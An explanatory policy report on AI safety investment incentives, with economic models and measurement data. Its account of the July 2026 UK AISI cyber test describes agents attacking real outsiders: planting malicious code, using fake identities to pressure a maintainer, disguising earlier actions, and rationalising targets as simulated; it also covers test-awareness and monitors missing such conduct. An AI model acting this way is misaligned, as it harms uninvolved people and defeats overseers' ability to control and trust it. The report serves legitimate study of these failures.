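# Government policy tools for raising investment in AI reliability and controllability

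## What reliability and controllability mean, and which tools governments have

Companies that develop AI decide how much money, staff and computing power to devote to making their systems dependable and keeping them under human control. Governments can influence those decisions by requiring companies to disclose what they do, backing technical standards, making companies pay for the harm they cause, and funding research.

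Most of this spending aims to improve one of two properties. Reliability is how consistently an AI system does what it should, including in untested conditions. Controllability is how far people can direct, correct, restrict and stop a system, including one that acts on its own.

An assistant that suggests drug doses to hospital doctors might be right for nearly every patient but wrong for small children with kidney disease, because its developers had few such cases to train and test it on. This assistant is unreliable but controllable, because a doctor can overrule it and the hospital can switch it off. An AI agent can have the opposite problem. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes an agent as a model connected to tools and designed to act across many steps on its own. Suppose a company tells an agent to tidy its files and blocks it from the payroll server. The agent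 cannot finish without payroll data, so it gets in with a password it came across. Even if it then tidies the files perfectly, it is hard to control, because it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction, listing reliability problems and loss of control as the two kinds of malfunction in general-purpose AI. It calls the performance of leading systems "jagged". At the time, these systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture or to recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. A buyer therefore cannot assume a system that succeeds at hard tasks will manage easy ones.

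### The July 2026 test in the United Kingdom

A well-documented failure of control happened inside a government laboratory. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Each model worked as an agent and had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute left internet access on and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity, in order to measure everything the models could do.

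In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations that had no part in the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5, a model that the US developer Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, accounted for 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent researched the project's maintainers, submitted its change, and created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent publicly offered to collaborate with other agents working on the same exercise, and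 later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it. The conduct had begun on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when data left a test machine through an anonymity network, and ended every run within an hour of the alert.

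The institute's choices contributed to this. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it look unsolvable by legitimate means. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it assumed that models with safety training did not need that instruction. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions for the intended solution.

AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis in October. AISI (2026) treated the incident as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably act as intended or respect its limits. To find out why, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) replayed the attack in a simulation without internet access. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted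 its malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, saying that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it questions.

With about four clarifications in place, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it carried on with the task instead of answering, it continued the attack in all 25 replays that contained all 16 clarifications. The researchers then added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK to the summary, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. An operator would normally put such an order in the instructions, not in a summary, so this figure does not measure everyday disobedience. The model often claimed, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated, and in some answers it cited the date, 2026, as a sign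 that the whole environment was artificial. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which favoured continuing the task.

Mythos 5 behaved worse than other models, but some of them misbehaved too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts Mythos 5's out-of-bounds runs at nine of 43. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Two models did so in 7 or 8% of runs, and the remaining four in 1% or fewer.

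Those rates are hard to interpret. Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also noted far more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test of alignment, and the researchers cannot separate better conduct from better detection of tests. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may look worse than it is. In 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that its tools were returning fabricated results, so it might have behaved differently on a real network. All of the evidence also comes from cybersecurity exercises, where the task is to attack something.

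Mythos 5 had the skill for that job but chose the wrong target. In the replays, evidence that the target was a real outsider did not change its course, but an explicit order not to attack did in 22 of 25 cases. The staff stopped it once they knew. Unreliability also played some part, because the model drew bad inferences about who was real and its answers to direct questions were a poor guide to what it would do. Greater ability would not obviously fix this. When Mythos 5 held back in the simulated scenarios, the main reason in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as failing to open an account, and a more capable model will meet fewer of those.

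### What counts as investment, and who does it

Safety investment is the money, staff and computing power that a developer commits, and the releases it delays or forgoes, to make its systems more reliable and controllable. A good part of it goes to testing. To test reliability, testers look for cases where a system errs, like that of the child with kidney disease. To test controllability, they have to establish whether a system will misbehave when it has the opportunity, which AISI considers a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring what the system can do.

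Developers also pay for better training methods. They can train a model on rare cases so that it makes fewer errors, or train it to change course when it encounters evidence of harm. Anthropic says it intends to work on the second. Interpretability research, the study of the computations inside a model, could help with both reliability and controllability. Järviniemi and colleagues had to rely heavily on the models' written reasoning and had no clear way to verify it. A method for checking that reasoning against the models' internal computations would have made their conclusions firmer.

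Monitoring means watching what a system does in use, and it can be expensive. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into outsiders' systems. It then discovered that the search had missed some records, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company widened the search to roughly 481 million records, had a Claude model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Monitors can also fail. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have flagged the conduct in the UK test, but it found that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

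Other work focuses on the systems around the model. Security measures keep outsiders from stealing or hijacking a system and keep an agent inside its intended network. Kumari points out that ordering an agent to stay away from an outside service achieves little if the agent has a working password and a route to the service. Firms can give an agent only the access its task requires and build in a way to halt it that does not depend on its cooperation. The chipmaker Nvidia, for instance, has proposed a hardware watchdog that sits outside both the agent and the software it runs on.

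Only developers can do some of this work. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish a task, but they lacked the information about its training needed to confirm this. Other work falls to downstream firms, which build products on a general model supplied by an upstream provider. The provider of the model inside the hospital assistant may never have thought about children's doses, so the firm that sells the assistant has to test for them. Universities work on methods. Government institutes such as AISI and nonprofit groups such as METR test models, and Anthropic has given METR records of its incidents for independent review. Philanthropic donors pay for part of the university and nonprofit work.

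People from most of these groups drew up the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single actor can ensure that AI agents are reliable and secure. A government rule aimed only at model developers will therefore leave some of the necessary work undone.

### Four tools and three ways to change an incentive

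A lack of knowledge explains only part of the problem. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and more accountability. AISI, for example, already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations but had not applied them in the one that went wrong. Companies have a further reason to do too little, because some of the harm falls on people who are neither their customers nor their employees, such as the maintainer.

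Governments have four main tools for changing what companies find worth doing.

| What the government does | Which incentive changes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency requirements: makes developers publish how they test for and manage risks, and report serious incidents | Customers, investors and regulators can tell careful developers from careless ones, so care earns more | Developers, who collect and publish the information; taxpayers, for the office that checks it |
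| Technical standards: adopts a specification of adequate testing and control, and may require an audit against it | Falling short costs a company market access or legal protection | Developers and downstream firms, for compliance and audits |
| Liability rules: lets injured people claim damages | Harm to others becomes a cost to the company, so prevention saves it money | The liable company or its insurer, and customers through prices; victims, where the company cannot pay |
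| Public research funding: pays for research, computing power and test facilities | Safety methods become cheaper and better | Taxpayers |

A company that counts only its own gains and losses will add safety work as long as each addition earns or saves the company more than it costs. Governments can use these tools to raise that return, lower that cost, or set a minimum that applies regardless of what the company calculates.

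Transparency and liability mainly raise the return. AISI's comparison of eight models could do this, since a business choosing an agent would presumably care whether its rate of attacks on outsiders was 60% or zero. AISI could make the comparison because developers gave it access under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Raising the return leaves each company free to choose its own methods, so officials don't need to know which are best. But transparency works only if customers act on the information, and liability only if victims can prove their case.

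Research funding lowers the cost of testing AI models. Järviniemi and colleagues ran their experiments on a version of Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models that Anthropic had published a year earlier, so they did not have to build their own from scratch. Public money can pay for more such tools. If testing is cheaper, a company may test more, or it may run the same tests for less money, so its safety spending can fall without its systems getting worse.

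A mandatory standard sets a minimum. Kumari describes an open letter from October 2026 in which about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for mandatory containment standards across the industry, with frontier models cut off from outside networks at first. Such a standard applies even to companies that would not respond to pressure from customers or lawsuits. But the government has to know what to require and keep the requirements up to date, which is difficult in this field. For example, AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. A minimum also gives companies that already exceed it no reason to do more.

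One law can work in more than one of these ways. A disclosure law sets a minimum for what companies must publish but lets them decide how much safety work to do, in the hope that publicity will raise the return on that work. A liability law can include a safe harbour, which is legal protection for companies that meet a stated standard. Meeting the standard is voluntary, but companies have a financial reason to do so, especially if they fear lawsuits.

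## Why companies invest less in reliability and control than the public would want

Companies would make their products about as safe as the public wants, even without a law requiring it, if they and their customers knew how dangerous the products were, customers would pay more for safer ones, and nobody outside the sale got hurt. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield laid out this standard argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. They thought AI companies had weaker reasons to be careful than companies in most other industries.

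Four features of the AI business lead companies to invest less in reliability and control than the public would want. Accidents can hurt people who never bought the system, rivals can copy safety research, buyers have trouble telling a safe system from an unsafe one, and a slower developer may lose the market to a faster one.

### Harm that falls on outsiders

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger the car's owner, who might pay for better ones, but they also endanger pedestrians, who have no say in the purchase. Like the pedestrians, the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 attacked was put at risk by other people's decisions.

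An invented example, with purely illustrative numbers, shows how large the resulting shortfall can be. A developer is about to release a new model and can spend x million dollars on testing, better training and monitoring. If it spends nothing, the chance of a serious accident is 10%, and every $69 million it spends halves the chance that remains:

p(x) = 0.10 · e^(−x/100)

An accident would cost society $10 billion. The developer would bear $2 billion of that, through damages, repairs and lost customers, and other people would bear the remaining $8 billion. In millions of dollars, the developer's total expected cost is its safety spending plus its own expected loss:

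x + 2,000 · p(x) = x + 200 · e^(−x/100)

The developer does best financially by spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. At that point, the derivative of its total cost is zero, so 1 − 2 · e^(−x/100) = 0. Then e^(−x/100) is one half, and x = 100 · ln 2, or about 69. The developer spends about $69 million and accepts a 5% risk.

Someone who counted everybody's losses would instead minimise x + 10,000 · p(x), which is x + 1,000 · e^(−x/100). Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − 10 · e^(−x/100) = 0, so the best spending is x = 100 · ln 10, or about $230 million, which lowers the risk to 1%.

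| Safety spending ($ million) | Chance of accident | Developer's expected loss ($ million) | Everyone else's expected loss ($ million) | Total cost to society ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 69 (best for the developer) | 5% | 100 | 400 | 569 |
| 230 (best for society) | 1% | 20 | 80 | 330 |

The developer in this example underinvests without being ignorant or malicious. Raising its spending from $69 million to $230 million would cost it $161 million and save it only $80 million in expected losses. Other people would gain $320 million, but the developer decides how much to spend.

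By the same steps, a developer that would lose L million dollars in an accident spends 100 · ln(L/1,000) million dollars on safety. If it would lose $1 billion or less, it spends nothing, because even the first dollar of safety work would save it no more than a dollar. A company's safety spending can therefore fall to zero well before the amount it stands to lose does, which is one reason it matters that a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

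### Research that rivals can copy

Safety work can also benefit people outside the company that does it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, describes how a company pays for its safety measures but cannot capture all the benefits, which gives each company a reason to wait for others to pay.

Suppose the developer in the example has one rival with the same risks and the same stake, and the rival can copy all of its safety work for free. Preventing accidents at both companies is worth twice as much to society, so the best level of spending rises to 100 · ln 20, or about $300 million. The developer still spends $69 million, since the rival's accidents cost it nothing. The rival copies the work, which cuts its own risk to 5%, and has no reason to spend more. If the two companies shared the cost, they would spend about $139 million in total, even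 if neither cared about outsiders.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes small improvements to established training methods from exploratory research into new ways of building and controlling AI. Companies have made many of the small improvements, but Trout, who works for an AI insurer and argues for mandatory insurance, expects them to neglect exploratory research because its costs come up front and ideas spread to competitors more easily than machines do. Competition can make this worse, because each company has fewer sales over which to recover the fixed cost of the research.

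Some companies give research away, as Anthropic did with its auditing tool Petri. But a company can have good reasons to withhold it. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety work also makes models more capable, so sharing it could give an advantage to a rival or a hostile government. Secrecy lets the company keep more of the reward but leaves everyone else's systems less safe than they could be.

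### Buyers who cannot tell safe from unsafe

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how hidden quality can ruin a market. Suppose half the cars are sound and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are "lemons" worth $4,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer at most the average, $7,000, so an owner who wants $8,000 for a sound car keeps it. Buyers realise that mostly lemons are left and lower their offers, and more good cars leave the market. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains that the seller of a sound car would love to reveal its condition, but the buyer has no reason to believe the seller.

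The hospital buying the drug-dose assistant is in much the same position. It can try the assistant on ordinary patients, but it won't see many small children with kidney disease during a trial. If a careful developer and a careless one make the same promises, the hospital has no reason to pay the careful one more.

A developer also loses less after an accident if buyers can't tell which developers are more reliable. Suppose half of the $2 billion that the developer in the example stands to lose would come from customers leaving. If those customers stay because they can't tell whether another developer is any better, the potential loss falls to $1 billion, and the amount the developer is best off spending falls from $69 million to nothing.

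Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested how people choose in such a market. Over a series of rounds, participants made decisions such as whether a hotel review was fake. Each time, they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. The researchers varied the number of poor systems and what participants could see about each one.

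Participants with no information about the AI systems used them too little when most were good and too much when most were bad, and they learned little over ten rounds. Showing them each system's accuracy score, which captured only part of its quality, helped them avoid bad systems often enough to make up for a doubling in the number of bad ones. It did not make them use AI more. Even participants with full information handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about a fifth of what they could have earned.

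The researchers set the share of bad systems themselves, so the experiment could not show whether sellers would cut quality in response. It also used accuracy, which is one of the easiest qualities to measure. A controllability score would be harder to trust, because a model may behave better only when it detects that it is being tested.

Sellers could in theory solve these problems themselves by disclosing their results, but Erlei and colleagues note that in practice companies tend to publish flattering results and leave out or bury the rest. In theory, the seller with the best results would publish them, then the second best, and so on, until buyers could infer that any seller who stayed silent had the worst.

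### A provider that pays in full for part of the gain

Many buyers of AI models are downstream firms, which have more to lose from a bad model than a casual user does. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) uses a mathematical model of one upstream provider and several competing downstream firms to work out how this affects safety spending. In Tsoy's example, several travel agencies use a chatbot for customer service, and it might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

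The order of moves matters a great deal:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. It bargains with each firm separately over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

Everyone anticipates the later steps. Accidents cost the downstream firms money, through fines or damaged reputations, but don't directly cost the provider anything. The provider cares about safety only because firms will pay more for a safer model.

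The provider pays for safety data before it bargains with the firms that use its model. They then split the gain from the safer model according to their bargaining power, so the provider bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. A provider that charges flat subscriptions and has the same bargaining power as its customers keeps half of the gain. Its safety data also loses some value when firms use the model for their own tasks, which Tsoy represents with an exponent between 0 and 1. If that exponent is 0.5 and the firms still add data of their own, this provider collects 0.5^(1/(1 − 0.5)), or a quarter, of the safety data that would maximise the whole industry's profit. The firms would willingly help pay for the rest as a group, but each one bargains separately.

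How the provider charges also affects how much it invests in safety. Charging for each unit of text raises the downstream firm's cost per sale, and Tsoy finds that the provider then invests less in safety than it does under subscriptions. A provider with many customers invests more, since one round of safety training benefits all of them. With enough customers, it can invest so much that the downstream firms stop investing in safety themselves.

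Downstream firms, by contrast, can be tempted to overspend on safety. A travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs than its rivals and can take customers from them. Because part of each agency's gain is its rivals' loss, all the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. If competition is strong enough, they also spend more than would be best for companies and consumers combined. Tsoy's formula puts that threshold at eight firms when products are halfway between unrelated and identical.

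Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. If that harm were counted, the agencies might be spending too little on safety rather than too much. More competition also doesn't always increase safety. Extra rivals shrink each firm's sales, which reduces the money a safer chatbot can save, so each firm aims for less safety.

The model covers ordinary errors that become steadily rarer as developers add training data, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. It also assumes a single provider, similar downstream firms, and a market in which access to AI doesn't let one firm drive out the rest. The model fits chatbots at travel agencies fairly well, but it doesn't fit an agent that attacks strangers.

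### Races in which speed competes with safety

Safety work takes time, and a developer with close rivals loses sales while it does that work. If the developer with the $2 billion stake loses fifty cents of business to a competitor for every dollar it spends on safety, it now minimises 1.5x + 200 · e^(−x/100). It spends about $29 million and accepts a risk of 7.5%. If each dollar of safety work costs it a full dollar of lost business, it spends nothing. The level of spending that is best for society barely changes, because the customers who went to the competitor still got a product.

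The strength of this pressure depends on how much a company gains by being first. Askell and colleagues noted that late entrants can learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research, and that in many markets they do better than the pioneer. They presented their analysis as a pessimistic case in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They also doubted that the race has an end point, since companies may simply keep competing to stay ahead.

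*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) when being first matters enormously. AGI is a system that can do a wide range of mental work as well as people or better. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but slows its arrival.

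When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. The industry as a whole moves faster, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives.

Beyond a certain number of firms, each firm expects to lose, on balance, from achieving AGI, because the chance of catastrophe outweighs the prize, but it races anyway. Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit the firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). To use invented numbers, a firm might value winning at minus 10 after counting the danger, and a rival's victory at minus 30. Staying out would leave it with about minus 30, so it does better by trying to win.

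Whether giving firms more resources is dangerous depends on the same threshold. More money or computing power for each firm always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they have room to work on both speed and safety. Above the threshold, it raises the risk. Restricting computing power could therefore reduce the danger in a crowded industry but increase it in a concentrated one. To tell which kind the real industry is, a government would need to know how much companies think AGI is worth and how likely they think disaster is, and both are hard to find out.

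Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find three other policies that can help in some circumstances, including consolidation and commitment. On consolidation, Dziuda suggested combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. On commitment, if one firm can convincingly bind itself to a slower and safer course, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Such a commitment is hard to make convincing because a firm that could quietly speed up again would gain by doing so. This may be why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, because a rule that binds everyone removes the need to trust a competitor's promise.

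The remaining policy is a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed. It could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. But in this model, adding another ordinary competitor would make things worse, so a public project helps only if it stays cautious when it falls behind.

Tsoy's findings on competition are compatible with those of Bueno de Mesquita's group because they concern different harms. Tsoy's travel agency bears the cost of its own chatbot's mistakes, so a safer chatbot helps it win customers. In the AGI race, a catastrophe harms everyone alike, so avoiding it gives no firm an edge over the others. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a stronger version of that result, in which the shared catastrophe does not affect each side's choice between racing and waiting. This result depends on the strong assumption that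 the winner takes everything and the runner-up loses its independence.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumptions behind such models. It argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than racers believe, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, a racer can't assume its rivals will move at the same speed whatever it does, and it may benefit from holding back. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether rivals would slow down in response, which can't be settled with a mathematical model.

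Some evidence suggests that the pressure is real. Trout cites OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems, and press reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after release. These are individual episodes from 2024 and 2025, and companies can have other reasons for closing a team or rushing a test.

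### How much it might be worth spending

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) tries to estimate how much spending would be right for the worst AI risks. Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the $10 million at which US government agencies typically value a life when they weigh safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US economic output per person. As a rough comparison, he cites Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

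The calculation then needs to know what the money can buy. Jones's baseline assumes:

- a 1% risk that AI causes human extinction, which materialises once, ten years from now
- that money can remove at most half of this risk
- that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part
- that only people alive today count

As in the developer example, he assumes that each further dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, but here part of the risk remains however much is spent. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Changing one assumption at a time alters that figure a lot.

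| Change from Jones's baseline | Best annual spending (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5 |

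The best amount to spend can also be zero. Jones derives a rule of thumb for this, which multiplies the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5) by the number of years (10) and by the value of the lives at stake, in years of GDP per person (0.6). The baseline product is 3. If the product is below 1, even the first dollar of spending does less than a dollar of good. That would happen if the risk were 0.1%, or if the money were five times less effective. The developer stops spending for the same reason once its stake falls to $1 billion.

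Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from ranges he considered reasonable, including a risk between 0 and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them. When he allowed the risk to be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs in which the best level was zero fell to about 13%.

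The averages depend on those ranges, and the range for effectiveness is close to guesswork, because nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of research removes. But halving the assumed value of a life still leaves optimal spending above 8% of GDP. Anyone who defends spending almost nothing has to believe that the risk is far below 1% or that money can do little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) in an interview for Stanford's business school that he couldn't name the right figure, but that it was far above current spending. Even 1% of US GDP would be more than $310 billion a year.

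Jones gives a figure for the country as a whole and doesn't specify how much should come from companies. But he expects the market to fall short, and describes the externalities of the AI laboratories' decisions as huge.

### What the market already rewards

Companies still have reasons to make their systems safe. A chatbot that makes things up annoys customers, and Trout argues that a developer that solved the problem would gain a large advantage over its competitors. Unreliable systems also sell badly where mistakes are expensive, as in a bank's core business. Making these products safer often means making them better, so companies pay for safety out of self-interest. For instance, developers have spent years refining training on human feedback, a safety method they still rely on for their best models.

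Business customers add to the pressure, because they have their own reputations to protect and want the agents they deploy to follow instructions and stop when told. Askell and colleagues add that the people who run and staff AI companies care about more than profit, and that their other motives mostly favour caution. Competition can in theory even produce more safety than is efficient, when firms use safety to take customers from one another.

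Companies have the strongest incentive to prevent harms that are frequent and visible and that fall on their customers. Trout sorts accidents by who suffers them and how often they happen, and the incentive weakens as accidents become rarer or fall on people other than customers.

| Example, from Trout | Who is hurt | How often | What the market does about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a user faulty advice | Customer | Often | Rewards prevention well, if users can see the difference |
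| A coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down many companies' systems | Customers | Rarely | Rewards prevention less, since buyers can't observe the risk beforehand |
| A model reproduces someone's copyrighted work | Outsider | Often | Does little unless the outsider can claim damages |
| A model under test escapes to other servers and commits major cybercrimes | Outsiders | Rarely | Does least |

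Even customers can go a long time without noticing some of the harm a product does to them. Trout mentions the ways companies collect and use personal data, and chats that gradually reinforce a user's delusions.

Companies also underinvest in control. Customers will pay for an agent that obeys them, but they have less reason to pay for one that respects other people's limits. A customer may prefer an agent that gets around someone else's restriction and finishes the job over one that stops.

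AI researchers seem to think the shortfall is real. In a survey that Trout cites, 70% of machine-learning experts said that safety research should get more or much more priority. When the question included everyday problems such as biased decisions among its examples of safety research, the total stayed about the same, but fewer people chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are more neglected than everyday ones. However, the survey only covers experts' opinions and doesn't measure what companies spend.

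A company might still take care because it fears a disaster would ruin the whole industry, itself included. But this incentive is weakened because its careful competitors would share the damage to the industry's reputation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators recognized that an accident at one company could hurt them all, and they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Trout considers it an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but it was backed by the threat of government action, and the operators created it only after the accident.

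## How investment in reliability and control is measured

A government that wants the developer in the example to raise its safety spending from $69 million to $230 million first needs to know the current figure. Otherwise it can't tell how large the shortfall is, or whether a new law has reduced it. The same problem applies to the Singapore Consensus. Bengio and colleagues say its purpose is to drive investment in safety research so that the research keeps pace with advances in AI's abilities, and nobody can check that without measuring the investment.

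A government could count research budgets, staff, computing power, published papers, or the releases that companies delay or cancel. Figures for 2025 and 2026 are patchy, and most miss much of what companies do internally.

### Research budgets

Spending is the obvious measure because it puts salaries, chips and outside contracts on one scale, but the data are hard to get. People who compile totals can see the grants that donors announce, but they rarely see what companies spend on their own research. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, gives a figure of $110 million to $130 million for 2024, which is now mainly of historical interest.

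Anthropic had to describe its finances in detail as it prepared to sell shares to the public, but its draft prospectus did not disclose how much it had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In the draft, Anthropic warned investors that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

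Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's later public filing that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Anthropic has separately estimated that safety took about 6% of its research computing in one week of July. If 6% of the $5.93 billion went to safety, safety computing at this one company would have cost around $350 million in six months, nearly three times the 2024 figure. This estimate is rough because the July week falls outside the half-year and some of the $5.93 billion paid for internal use other than research. It also excludes safety researchers' salaries.

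Government budgets are easier to find but no more informative. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, counts about $20.4 billion in US government contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024, and $454.4 million committed by the United Kingdom in 2024. These totals cover all AI, so they don't show how much went to reliability or control.

### Staff

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Its author had earlier estimated 300 and 100 for 2022. The author listed as many organisations as possible, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made an intuitive guess at the number of staff in each.

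The technical list includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 on Meta's safety team. Together the four companies have 90, about 15% of the total, and AISI alone has another 50.

The company staff numbers in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* are probably too low. One reader said that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. The author had tried to count only teams that work on safety full-time, and acknowledged that many other employees might work on it occasionally. Another reader noticed that the new analysis had raised the estimates for past years, and suggested that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100%. The author also told a commenter that the share of staff working on AI safety at the non-technical organisations was a guess.

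Even the growth since 2022 is uncertain, because the second count included organisations that the first had left out. The analysis estimates that technical safety staff grew by 21% a year. A reader compared this with figures suggesting that the number of people working on AI capabilities was growing by 30 to 40% a year. If both rates are right, the number of safety researchers is rising while their share of all AI researchers is shrinking, so a government would want to know both.

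### Computing power

The best figures from inside a company come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that safety took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in the sample week, and about 12% of the computing power used for research carried out by AI. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally.

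A single week may not be typical. Anthropic also acknowledges in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) that computing power is a poor measure of work that depends mainly on people. A researcher who spends a month working out how an agent might evade its monitors may use very little computing power.

Journalists also disagreed about what Anthropic had measured. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) interpreted the 12% as the share of research computing used by all AI-driven research. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described the 6 to 12% as going to "safety monitoring", which is only one kind of safety work. Soni's reading matches most of the coverage.

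OpenAI's best-known number is easy to misread. In August 2026 the company said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20% applies only to the work being monitored. It is not a share of OpenAI's chips, budget or staff. If a company has 100 units of computing work and monitors 50 of them, a 20% overhead adds 10 units, so monitoring takes up about 9% of the new total of 110. If the company monitors only 10 units, monitoring takes up about 2% of the total.

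### Published papers

Papers are easy to count because most are public. But there seems to be no 2025 or 2026 estimate of the share of AI papers that deal with safety, and any estimate would depend heavily on which papers were included.

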